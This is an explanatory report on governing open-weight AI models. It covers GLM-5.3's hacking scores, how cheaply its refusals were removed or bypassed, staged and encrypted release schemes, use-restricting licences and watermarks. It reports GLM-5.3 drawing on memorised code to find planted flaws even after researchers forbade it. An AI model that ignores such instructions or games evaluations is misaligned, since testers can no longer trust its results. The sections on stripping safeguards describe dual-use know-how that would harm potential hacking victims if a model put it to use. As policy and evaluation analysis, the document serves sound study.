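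The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, six steps fewer than K3. The simulated network had no active defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off a security alert, so a real company should be harder to attack.

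Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 flaws, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In early October, after testing GLM-5.2, the institute had reported that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread only to a limited extent among open models. Four weeks later, it reported that GLM-5.3 scored an average of 8.34 out of 16, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced tier on eight flaws, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. All 41 tasks cost about $679 in usage fees, less than $17 each.

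### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, published its own study of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The study supports Anthropic's policy of restricting access to its strongest hacking models. The main comparison was with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but withheld from general release. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarises the results:

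| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of a program, on 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the second test.

In another trial, GLM-5.3 examined a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is a single demonstration, but it is in some ways more worrying than the ExploitBench scores, because ExploitBench uses known flaws that a model may have read about in training and runs V8 without the rest of the browser's protections.

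Anthropic then tested the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. Because a hosted model can have filters as well as trained refusals, this comparison shows what an attacker would face with each product, not which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

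Anthropic also made the altered copy described earlier, which had lost most of its refusals. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. An attacker may not need to remove them for many hacking tasks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular ran the released version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none of them. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. A model may refuse a blunt harmful question yet carry out a long technical job that serves the same purpose.

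Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its findings, but the other evidence mostly supports them. The Japanese and Irregular results agree with them on ability. In CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues quote, GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. However, the comparison with the Mythos of April flatters GLM-5.3. It had roughly caught up with that model, but Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 was still well ahead at building exploits. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 at 78.0%.

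### Why such tests are hard to compare

GLM-5.3's published scores on ExploitBench vary widely. The table puts them on the same 16-point scale.

| Tester | Average score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first run | 0.61 | One attempt per flaw |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, second run | 8.34 | One attempt per flaw, with corrected settings |
| Z.ai | 8.70 | The developer's own test |
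| CAISI | About 9.8 | Best of three attempts per flaw |

In the first Japanese run, GLM-5.3 did worse than its predecessor. The institute examined the records and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. Its testers changed three settings for how the software handled the model's reasoning between steps, and the average rose almost fourteenfold. If they had trusted the first result, they would have reported that a dangerous model was nearly harmless. They changed all three settings at once, so they don't know which one mattered most.

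A worst-case test has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because testers have to choose the modifications as well as the settings. If D is a model's dangerous ability after a modification, then:

highest D among the modifications tried ≤ highest D among all modifications the attacker can afford

A high score shows that a model can be dangerous, but a low score may only mean that the testers missed a better method. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, their agents used simple tools, and they did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI's filter had removed.

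The result of testing a modified model also depends on the attacker's budget. OpenAI assumed at least a million dollars, while Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals apparently cost about a thousandth of that. A model that seems safe against an attacker with $1,200 might fail against one with a million dollars, so developers would need to state the budget for their results to be comparable.

The way testers count successes can change how capable a model appears. Mythos Preview produced 56 exploits in 410 attempts, a success rate of 14%. Anthropic also reported that the model could run its own code through 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51%, when success under either of two versions of the instructions counted. The 51% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry in private, and the 14% figure to one who gets only one chance.

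GLM-5.3's score may also overstate how well it would find flaws in software it has never seen, because it may remember the code it was tested on. Researchers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can make a planted flaw easy to spot. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code even after the researchers explicitly forbade it.

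### Toolkits for testing altered models

Public toolkits could make the tests more consistent. *TamperBench* searches many attacks and settings for the most harmful result, so its findings depend less on which attack a tester picks and how well they tune it. But it mainly measures whether the model will comply with harmful requests, and its published comparison covered only small models.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares a model before and after someone removes its safeguards. This is closer to the first stage of OpenAI's study. The second stage, training the model to become better at a dangerous task, needs specialist data and realistic tests, which are harder to put in a toolkit. In biology, OpenAI had PhD scientists write out laboratory protocols that they had used and that were not online. A computer can check an exploit by running it, which may be one reason the outside tests of 2026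 concentrated on hacking.

Cost limits the toolkits too. *TamperBench* runs nine kinds of tampering in 40 configurations each, for a total of 360 runs. If every run cost $10,500, the earlier estimate for fine-tuning K3.1 Pro, the full set would cost about $3.8 million. Most attacks on refusals need far less training than that estimate assumes, but a small research group still couldn't run the full set on the largest models.

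Casper and colleagues call tampering evaluations necessary for judging the real-world risks of open-weight models. It is difficult for outsiders to run them early enough to affect a release. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, while the model was still available only as a hosted service. CAISI could have modified GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, but it was too late for any findings to stop that release. A worst-case test can inform the decision to release weights only if the developer runs it or gives outside testers the weights in advance.

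## Releasing in stages or in part

In a staged release, a developer holds back a model's weights while gradually giving more people access through its own servers. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, withholding the weights for two weeks because the model was better at hacking than the company had expected. A developer can also publish only some of the weights, or publish them in a form that runs only under certain conditions.

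### What each step can teach a developer

A staged release usually moves from internal use to vetted partners, then to an API and then to public weights. During internal use, problems are easy to fix because the developer can retrain the model or drop it without affecting anyone else. But staff mostly test for problems they have already thought of.

Vetted partners bring skills the developer may lack. A security company, for example, can judge whether a model finds flaws that matter in real software. The developer can end partners' access at any time if they use the model on its servers. Giving them the weights lets them also try fine-tuning the model, which comes closest to testing it under the conditions of an open release, but a leak from one partner would be as permanent as publication.

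An API brings in many more users and lets the developer log what they do. Casper and colleagues recommend partial access before a full release because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards, or its release plans, in time. But the developer learns little about tampering from an ordinary API, since users can't change the weights. It may also learn little about serious misuse, because someone who knows the weights are coming in two weeks has good reason to wait for them rather than experiment on an account the developer can monitor.

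A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a serious flaw with probability p, and a stage detects such a flaw with probability c. If the stage finds nothing, the remaining probability of a flaw is:

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw (p) and a 60% chance that a release stage would reveal it (c), a clean result lowers the probability of the flaw to about 4%. For a flaw that appears only after someone fine-tunes the model, c may be close to zero at every stage before the weights are published, so the probability would stay near 10% however long the developer waits.

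Releasing a model in stages also helps only if a bad result can stop the release. *Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should publish weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks, and notes that the industry has no common standard for making this decision. One company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or choose who uses it, and other people can train it further.

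### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it was "taking a staged approach to release", in a statement reproduced by traeai. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company planned to give the model to a small group of launch partners, expand that group, and publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

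Z.ai described three protections: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It also said that a "trusted access" programme would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Of these measures, only the training is part of the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

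Z.ai widened access to GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. By late August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed the model as available through Z.ai's API and to subscribers paying $18 a month or more. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, had already been popular on other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, so many people had tried it without knowing who made it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
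| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and starts the limited release |
| 27 August | The weights of GLM-5.3-Flash are available |
| 28 August | Z.ai announces that the GLM-5.3 weights are available |
| 31 August | The startup Abliteration launches a service based on an altered copy |
| 2 September | Downloads reach 94,403 for GLM-5.3 and 441,348 for Flash |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability |

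The date of the main release is slightly uncertain. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), published on 29 August, agrees, reporting that Z.ai had announced the weights the previous evening. noze's *GLM-5.3*, also the source of the download figures, gives 25 August. Z.ai may have uploaded the files a few days before announcing them.

Only Flash came out under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The full model has its own, similar licence with one added condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it sells access to the model as a service and its group earns more than $10 billion in any twelve months. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosts, but a startup like Abliteration falls far below the threshold.

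### What two weeks could achieve

The delay gave Z.ai time to test the model and retrain its refusals, and gave its partners a short head start in looking for flaws in their own software. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

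Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, and two weeks is a short time for that. Defenders had months of early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and according to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Two weeks is also short for outside testing, since CAISI took 22 days to test GLM-5.2.

Anthropic's tests of the released model showed that the extra safety work didn't produce refusals that hold up. Three days after the weights came out, Abliteration was selling access to an altered copy. The refusals may have been even weaker before the two-week delay, but nobody has published a comparison of the model before and after. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay accomplished.

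KIberblick also argues that the release helps attackers less than it seems to, because the model is so large. The full version takes up 1,508 gigabytes and the most heavily quantized one 217. A computer costing a little over €10,000 can barely hold a mid-sized version. KIberblick reasons that anyone who can afford that computer could already have paid about $20 for access to a hosted model. But it acknowledges that a hosted model's provider can block an attack. Customers of a company like Abliteration also don't need the hardware.

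A longer delay would have kept this model out of circulation, but Z.ai had already released much of what was needed to build it. According to its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June. A well-funded group could in principle have trained them further in a similar way, though it would have had to build the training tasks itself. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore also has to consider what others could turn it into.

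### Shorter gaps before other releases

Moonshot left 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and its deadline for publishing the weights. If Wagner is right that GLM-5.3 was the first model with such a delay publicly presented as a safety measure, Moonshot didn't present its own that way. The 11 days were still long enough for the joint British and American assessment, but AISI planned to run its standard hacking tests only after the weights came out.

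Z.ai had left a gap of only three days in June. Subscribers got GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and everyone else got the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The increase to two weeks is a real change in practice, but two weeks is still too short for most of what a staged release could do.

A download site can add a stage between API access and full publication by asking people to apply for the files. Hugging Face's demonstration page, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, recreates Z.ai's partner application form using the site's own access controls, and a person reviews each request.

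### Splitting a model between a device and a server

A model's layers run in sequence, so different computers can run different layers. In a split deployment, the developer publishes the first and last layers and keeps the middle ones on its server. The user's device runs the first layers on the request and sends their output to the server, which runs the middle layers and returns the result. The device then runs the last layers to produce the next token.

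The developer can still close accounts, replace its part of the model, and run a probe like Anthropic's on the activity it receives. The user's exact words never leave the device, but this protects privacy only partly, because text can often be reconstructed from a model's internal activity.

The main drawback is delay. With 5,120 numbers per token at two bytes each, a 1,000-token request becomes about 10 megabytes of data. Each new token of the answer then needs another round trip. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the model can't generate more than 20 tokens a second, however fast the computers are.

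An attacker could try to rebuild the missing part. If the server only multiplied its input by a block of weights W, an input with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else would return one column of W, and 5,120 such inputs would reveal the whole block. Real layers are more complex, so an attacker would need many more examples and would get only an approximate copy. This is easier the fewer layers the developer keeps, but if the developer keeps most of them, the service is little different from an API. The attacker also controls the first layers and could alter their activity before sending it, so that the probe detects nothing suspicious.

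### Tying a model to particular hardware

A developer can publish the weights in encrypted form and give the key only to approved chips. Each chip uses a secret installed by its manufacturer to sign a statement of what software it is running. If the signature is valid and the developer has approved the software, the developer's server sends the key to a protected part of the chip, which decrypts the weights and runs the model. The owner of the computer can use the model but can't read or change its weights.

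The approved software can include a filter, so this is the only arrangement in which a filter could stay active on a machine the user owns. The user's requests also stay on that machine. The developer can make keys expire, which would let it retire a faulty version, but users would then depend on the developer for renewals. The model also runs only on supported chips, usually somewhat more slowly, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

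Attackers can look for errors in the approved software or measure the chip while it works. Researchers have extracted secrets from several commercial processors with protected areas of this kind. The defence also gets weaker as the model becomes more popular, because one successful extraction gives everyone the weights. If 10,000 machines held a copy and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken into during a year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

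1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. A toy version, far too simple to be secure, shows how. The user picks a secret number, 1,001, and hides each private number by adding a random multiple of the secret to it:

3 becomes 3 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,010

4 becomes 4 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,009

Suppose the server's model has the weights 2 and 5. The server computes 2 × 7,010 + 5 × 5,009 = 39,065 without learning the 3 or the 4. The user divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 26, which equals 2 × 3 + 5 × 4.

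Secure versions also add a small random error to each hidden number. These errors grow with every operation, and controlling them takes a lot of computation. Slowdowns of thousands of times or more are common for large models. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take more than a day.

Running the model on encrypted requests protects the user's privacy and keeps the weights with the developer, so nobody can abliterate or fine-tune them without permission. But the host can't read the requests either, which rules out ordinary filters and makes the logs nearly useless. The host could run a filter on the encrypted data that blanks out the answer when triggered, but it still wouldn't know whose request had triggered it. Jailbreaks would still work, and attackers could test them unobserved.

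The developer could instead encrypt the weights and let users run the model on their own computers. The answers would be encrypted with the developer's key, so users would need the developer to decrypt each one. Anyone who stole the key could decrypt the whole model.

### Whether these count as open releases

None of these are open-weight releases by the usual definition, because in each case the public lacks a complete set of weights it can read and change. The table compares them by what people want from open models.

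| Form of access | Requests stay private | Free to fine-tune | Safe from withdrawal | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights for vetted recipients | Yes | Within their agreement | Largely | By recipients only |
| Ordinary API | No | As the developer allows | No | No |
| Split model | Partly | Published layers only | No | Published layers only |
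| Hardware lock | Yes | As the approved software allows | Only if keys never expire | No |
| Encrypted requests | Yes | As the developer allows | No | No |

A hardware lock could suit a hospital that mainly wants to keep patient records on its own machines. It would do little for a researcher studying how refusal works or a company that fears its supplier will retire the model. Vetted access to the full weights suits the researcher best, if someone approves the application.

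The reply is therefore right about the name, but it doesn't show that the arrangements are useless. They are better understood as closed deployments that give users more privacy or control than an ordinary API, and they could replace an open release for people who want only those things. For everyone else, they can at most be another stage before the weights come out, and publishing the weights would end any protection they gave.

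## Licences that restrict how a model may be used

Developers who release weights can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, such as spreading disinformation or giving unsupervised medical advice. Careful companies tend to follow such terms. But as of December 2024, no developer had gone to court to enforce them, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). The licences that leading open developers chose in 2026 mostly limit how large companies can make money from a model, and leave users' conduct to the law.

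### Closing an account or going to court

In early 2024 a political group supporting Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, used an OpenAI model to build a chatbot that imitated him in conversations with voters. OpenAI cited its usage policies and banned the developer's account, as Henderson and Lemley describe. The ban cut the chatbot off from the model, and OpenAI didn't need a court's permission to impose it.

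If the group had downloaded an open model instead, that model's developer would have had to find out about the chatbot, work out who ran it, and persuade a court to stop them. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction between cutting off access and threatening legal action. Without logs, the developer of an open model depends on other people to notice and report breaches. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its Llama models, for example, lists an email address for reporting violations.

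Developers of closed models don't enforce all their terms either. Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer requests for medical, legal and financial advice even when the provider's terms prohibited such uses.

### How a behavioural-use clause works

A licence is permission from someone who has the right to refuse it. Copyright lets a programmer stop other people from copying a program, and a licence allows them to copy it under certain conditions. Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, set few conditions, and none of them restrict what the program is used for. A behavioural-use licence permits any use of a model except for listed purposes.

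Contractor and colleagues, several of whom belong to the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, which promotes such licences, wrote sample clauses based on the documented weaknesses of particular models. One weather model was trained only on data from the northeastern United States and performed poorly elsewhere, so its clause forbids using it to forecast weather outside that region. A sound classifier performed poorly on noisy recordings, so its clause forbids using it to identify people for legal or security purposes that could affect their liberty or livelihood.

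Users can easily tell whether they are complying with the weather clause, but broader clauses are harder to apply. The licence for JSON, a common data format, for example, requires that people use the software "for Good, not Evil", and Contractor and colleagues remark that most users can probably convince themselves they aren't doing evil.

A licence can reach later users by requiring anyone who shares the model to pass on its restrictions. OpenRAIL licences work this way, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). Anyone may use, change and redistribute the model without other limits, as long as the restrictions go with it. Suppose Ana releases a model, Ben fine-tunes it and Chloe downloads Ben's version. Ben must include Ana's restrictions in his own licence, so they are meant to bind Chloe too, although she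 has never dealt with Ana.

Meta's Llama licences use a similar method. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes a separate acceptable use policy part of the agreement and requires a licence notice in every distributed copy. Under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), accessing or using the model counts as agreeing to the policy.

### Rapid adoption up to 2024

In January 2024, 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face stated a licence. McDuff and colleagues counted how many used one from the RAIL family:

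| Date | Repositories with a RAIL licence | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence, which also restricts conduct. Only Apache, at 38.1%, was more common than RAIL. But RAIL came fourth when McDuff and colleagues counted downloads, so many of the most downloaded models used other licences.

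The number of repositories also overstates how many developers deliberately chose these terms. Image generators were the most common kind of model with a behavioural-use licence, because Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, had one. Its licence required anyone who adapted the model to pass the restrictions on, so one company's decision could account for thousands of repositories.

McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences and sorted 77 clauses into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Fewer covered medical or military uses, and one written for coding models forbade generating malware to harm computer systems. The researchers interviewed four people who had released models or software under such licences, and one said that drafting licences was "not our expertise". McDuff and colleagues recommend a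 standard set of clauses with optional additions for fields such as medicine.

### Licences on leading open models in 2026

Meta did a lot to spread behavioural-use licences through Llama, but it has since released a model without one. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). It also promised to release the weights of its stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026).

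*Meta AI*, a page by the model-hosting company Baseten, also mentions a usage policy for Muse Glimmer. Apache 2.0 contains no such policy, so a separate one would bind only people who had agreed to it.

| Model | Limits on conduct | Limits on commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama models | An acceptable use policy with a long list of forbidden uses | Extra terms for the largest companies (for Llama 2, those with over 700 million monthly users) |
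| Muse Glimmer | None in Apache 2.0 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Users must obey the law | Large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, and very successful products must display the model's name |
| GLM-5.3 | None beyond the review of large hosts | Hosts in groups earning over $10 billion a year must pass Z.ai's security review |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash | None | None |

The last two models use the MIT licence. Even Z.ai's stricter terms for the full GLM-5.3 don't forbid any particular use.

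Kimi K3's licence, which Moonshot AI publishes with the weights, is almost entirely about commerce. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue from all sources in any twelve months. A product that uses K3 must display the model's name prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Neither rule applies to a company that uses the model only internally.

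The licence's only rule about conduct is that users must comply with applicable laws, which they have to do anyway. The licence expressly allows people to fine-tune or otherwise modify K3, so removing the model's refusals doesn't breach it. A company could also sell access to the altered model without asking Moonshot if its revenue stayed below the threshold.

Moonshot has tightened its commercial terms over time. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the company's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only the rule about displaying the name. Z.ai's threshold is 500 times higher than Moonshot's new threshold of $20 million, which Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

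The new terms seem to have given Moonshot some bargaining power. It sought up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon's Bedrock had added K3 under a revenue-sharing deal and that Alibaba Cloud had a similar one. *免费的代价* ("The price of free"), from the Chinese outlet TMTPost, describes a wider trend of Chinese developers turning open-source licences into a way to charge for models.

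A developer that has to approve every large host could also use these deals to require safety filters and logs. The reports on Moonshot's deals describe only revenue sharing, and the public licence doesn't require hosts to use any safeguards.

### What it would take to win a case

Amazon is easy to identify and has a lot to lose from a dispute, but a conduct clause has to work against people who may be hard to identify and may not care about their reputation. According to Contractor and colleagues, a developer can sue someone who breaks a licence either for infringing its intellectual property or for breach of contract.

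A copyright claim requires a copyright in the weights, and Henderson and Lemley think US law probably doesn't give developers one. Copyright protects only what a human author creates, and an automated process sets the weights. A court might also see the weights as purely functional, which would rule out copyright.

A developer could argue instead that the weights contain memorised passages from training text it owns. But companies sued by publishers usually argue the opposite. OpenAI told a court that its model's reproduction of New York Times articles was "highly anomalous".

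Even if copyright protects model weights, it may not let the owner enforce rules about how a model is used. In 2008 a US appeals court held that a programmer could enforce the terms of an open-source licence through copyright. In 2010 another US appeals court held that a copyright claim requires a link between the broken term and a right that copyright grants, such as the right to make copies. Terms without that link are ordinary promises, enforceable only under contract law. A ban on using a model for medical advice looks more like a promise, because the harm comes from the advice and not from copying the model.

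A contract can be valid without copyright, but it binds only the people who made it. Someone who clicks "I agree" before downloading has probably made one, but someone who gets the file from a friend may never have seen the terms. A court might not accept a line in the policy saying that use counts as agreement. Henderson and Lemley expect that developers often won't have a valid contract with the people they want to sue. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows.

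The developer then has to detect the breach. Anyone can see a website that sells fake nude images, but a phishing email written by an open model looks like any other email. Contractor and colleagues suggest that licences for uses that are hard to detect could require yearly audits or regular reports, which a company might accept but people planning a crime would ignore.

Next, the developer needs a defendant it can name and a court with jurisdiction over that person. Many people who misuse models are anonymous or live in another country. Legal fees are a smaller problem. Henderson and Lemley point out that the developers include some of the world's largest companies, and that lawyers might take the worst cases for free.

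Finally, a developer that wins a lawsuit over a licence breach may still achieve little. A court can order a company to stop using a model and punish it if it doesn't, but it can't remove an anonymous user's copies. Damages may also be small, since contract law mainly compensates the parties to the agreement. If someone uses an open model to make sexual images of a classmate, the classmate suffers the harm, and the developer may have no loss that a court can measure in money.

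This analysis is about US law, and courts elsewhere may decide differently.

### The cases so far

Developers of open image models have had good opportunities to test these licences. Henderson and Lemley note that nearly all such models come with terms that would forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent. Many people have used the models to make such images, but no developer had sued any of them by the end of 2024, and none seems to have done so since.

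In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued over websites that used modified open models to make nonconsensual nude images. The case relied on California's business law, so it didn't matter whether copyright covered the weights or whether the website owners had agreed to a licence. A public prosecutor can also act for the victims, which a developer suing for breach of contract doesn't do.

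Meta came closest to enforcing its rights against people who had its weights. In 2023 it sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting the first Llama model, but it gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Meta was trying to stop people from distributing the model, not to restrict how they used it.

### How terms get lost

Restrictions reach later users only if everyone along the way passes them on. Suppose each person who adapts and reposts a model keeps the licence 80% of the time. After three such steps, the chance that the terms are still attached is:

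0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

The 80% figure is invented, but small lapses add up at any realistic rate. Someone may forget to copy the licence file, or choose the MIT licence on an upload form because it is familiar. Losing the original terms mostly affects people who would have complied with them. For example, a hospital that downloads the third version may never learn that the original licence ruled out clinical use.

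Combining models or code makes it harder to keep track of which restrictions apply. McDuff and colleagues say that a project built from parts with different behavioural-use licences will probably have to follow the stricter restrictions. Some licences can't be combined at all. The GPL, a widely used open-source licence, sets requirements for later versions that may prevent a developer who uses GPL code from choosing an OpenRAIL licence. The researchers suggest tools that scan a project's components and report their restrictions, much as companies already do for ordinary software.

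The terms can also stop applying without anyone copying the weights. A user can publish a model's answers, and another developer can train a new model on them. Henderson and Lemley note that this second developer never agreed to the terms. The new model may have much of the original's ability, but its developer can release it under any licence.

### Why companies comply anyway

Contractor and colleagues don't expect developers to sue very often. They argue that companies review the licences of the software they use and follow the terms to avoid expensive lawsuits. A rough calculation shows why the same clause can affect a company and a criminal so differently:

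expected cost of a breach = P(developer finds out) × P(it can sue the right person) × P(it wins) × penalty

Suppose the penalty for breaking the licence is $1 million and the developer has a 30% chance of winning a lawsuit, given the doubts about copyright. A well-known company might face a 50% chance of detection and a 90% chance that the developer can then sue it, for an expected cost of $135,000. An anonymous user with a 1% chance of detection and a 50% chance of then being traced has an expected cost of $1,500. The company's customers and investors may also dislike a public dispute, even one the company would win.

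A licence can stop a bank from screening loan applicants with a model in a way the developer prohibited, even if nobody tests the clause in court. It also gives a download site a reason to remove a model that breaks the terms, and records what the developer considers misuse.

Some developers might not release a model without a licence that restricts its use. People interviewed by McDuff and colleagues said they wanted to share their work but worried about how others would use it, and a behavioural-use licence gave them a middle option. That is a benefit if the model is fairly harmless, but a licence on a dangerous model may make the developer more comfortable about releasing it without making the release much safer. In 2024, when a US agency asked about the effects of open models, Meta pointed to its usage guides and to the high-risk uses that the Llama 2 policy forbids. Henderson and Lemley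 advise policymakers to be sceptical of such assurances until a court has tested the terms.

### The open-source objection

The Open Source Definition doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour, so a licence that forbids military or medical use isn't open source, even if people can copy the model freely. Willison credits Moonshot with respecting a similar distinction by calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

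Programmers can combine open-source components without asking each author whether a project is acceptable. This would be much harder if every component's licence had a different list of forbidden purposes. Such lists also give private companies power over what other people do. Henderson and Lemley worry that broad terms discourage honest research and let companies block competitors. Llama 2's licence, for example, forbade using the model's output to improve most other language models, a rule Meta dropped with Llama 3.1.

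Critics of these licences would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban them by law. A statute applies to everyone, including people who never agreed to a licence, and it doesn't depend on copyright in the weights. Contractor and colleagues reply that laws take years to write and often lag behind the technology. A developer also knows limits of its model that no legislator will put in a statute, such as that its weather forecasts work only in one region.

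Each side has a good point about a different kind of clause. A warning about where a model fails is useful to honest users, who have every reason to follow it. A ban on fraud or harassment is aimed mainly at people who will ignore a licence, and prosecutors are better placed than developers to deal with them.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 combines licence terms with statutory duties. It requires certain developers to build in a hidden label that identifies AI-generated content, and to make licensees keep the label working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the label must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This duty to stop comes from the statute, so it applies even if copyright doesn't protect the weights, but a licensee who ignores it still has a working copy of the model.

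## Tracing copies and the role of hosting platforms

A developer that has published a model's weights can still sometimes recognise text the model generated, or an altered copy uploaded by someone else. Recognising these doesn't stop anyone from using a downloaded copy in private. It mainly helps people who can act on the information, such as the operators of model-sharing sites.

### Watermarks that a user can switch off

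A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a program can detect. In the best-known kind, before the model writes each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to label part of the vocabulary "green" and makes those tokens slightly more likely.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token passage, while a watermarked passage might contain 140. In standard deviations, the difference is:

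(140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

A count that high would occur by chance in roughly one passage in 100 million. Users of a hosted service can't skip the watermarking, but the watermarking software is separate from the model, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave it out, as they can a filter.

### A watermark in the weights

A developer can instead change the weights so that the model produces the pattern whenever it writes. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the last layer, a block of weights U that turns the model's internal activity into a score for every possible next token. They add a second block, ΔW:

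scores = (U + ΔW) × internal activity

ΔW contains a fixed set of green lists built from a secret key. The meaning of the text so far determines which lists get a boost. A paraphrase has a similar meaning, so the same lists tend to get a boost and the watermark can survive rewording.

To check a passage, the developer compares how likely its tokens are under the watermarked model and under the original:

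score = average over all tokens of log [ P(token | watermarked model) / P(token | original model) ]

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.50 in the watermarked model and 0.20, 0.15 and 0.40 in the original, the natural logarithms of the ratios are 0.41, −0.22 and 0.22, which average 0.14. Three tokens are too few to identify the source, but over 200 tokens the average is reliably higher for the watermarked model's text than for human writing.

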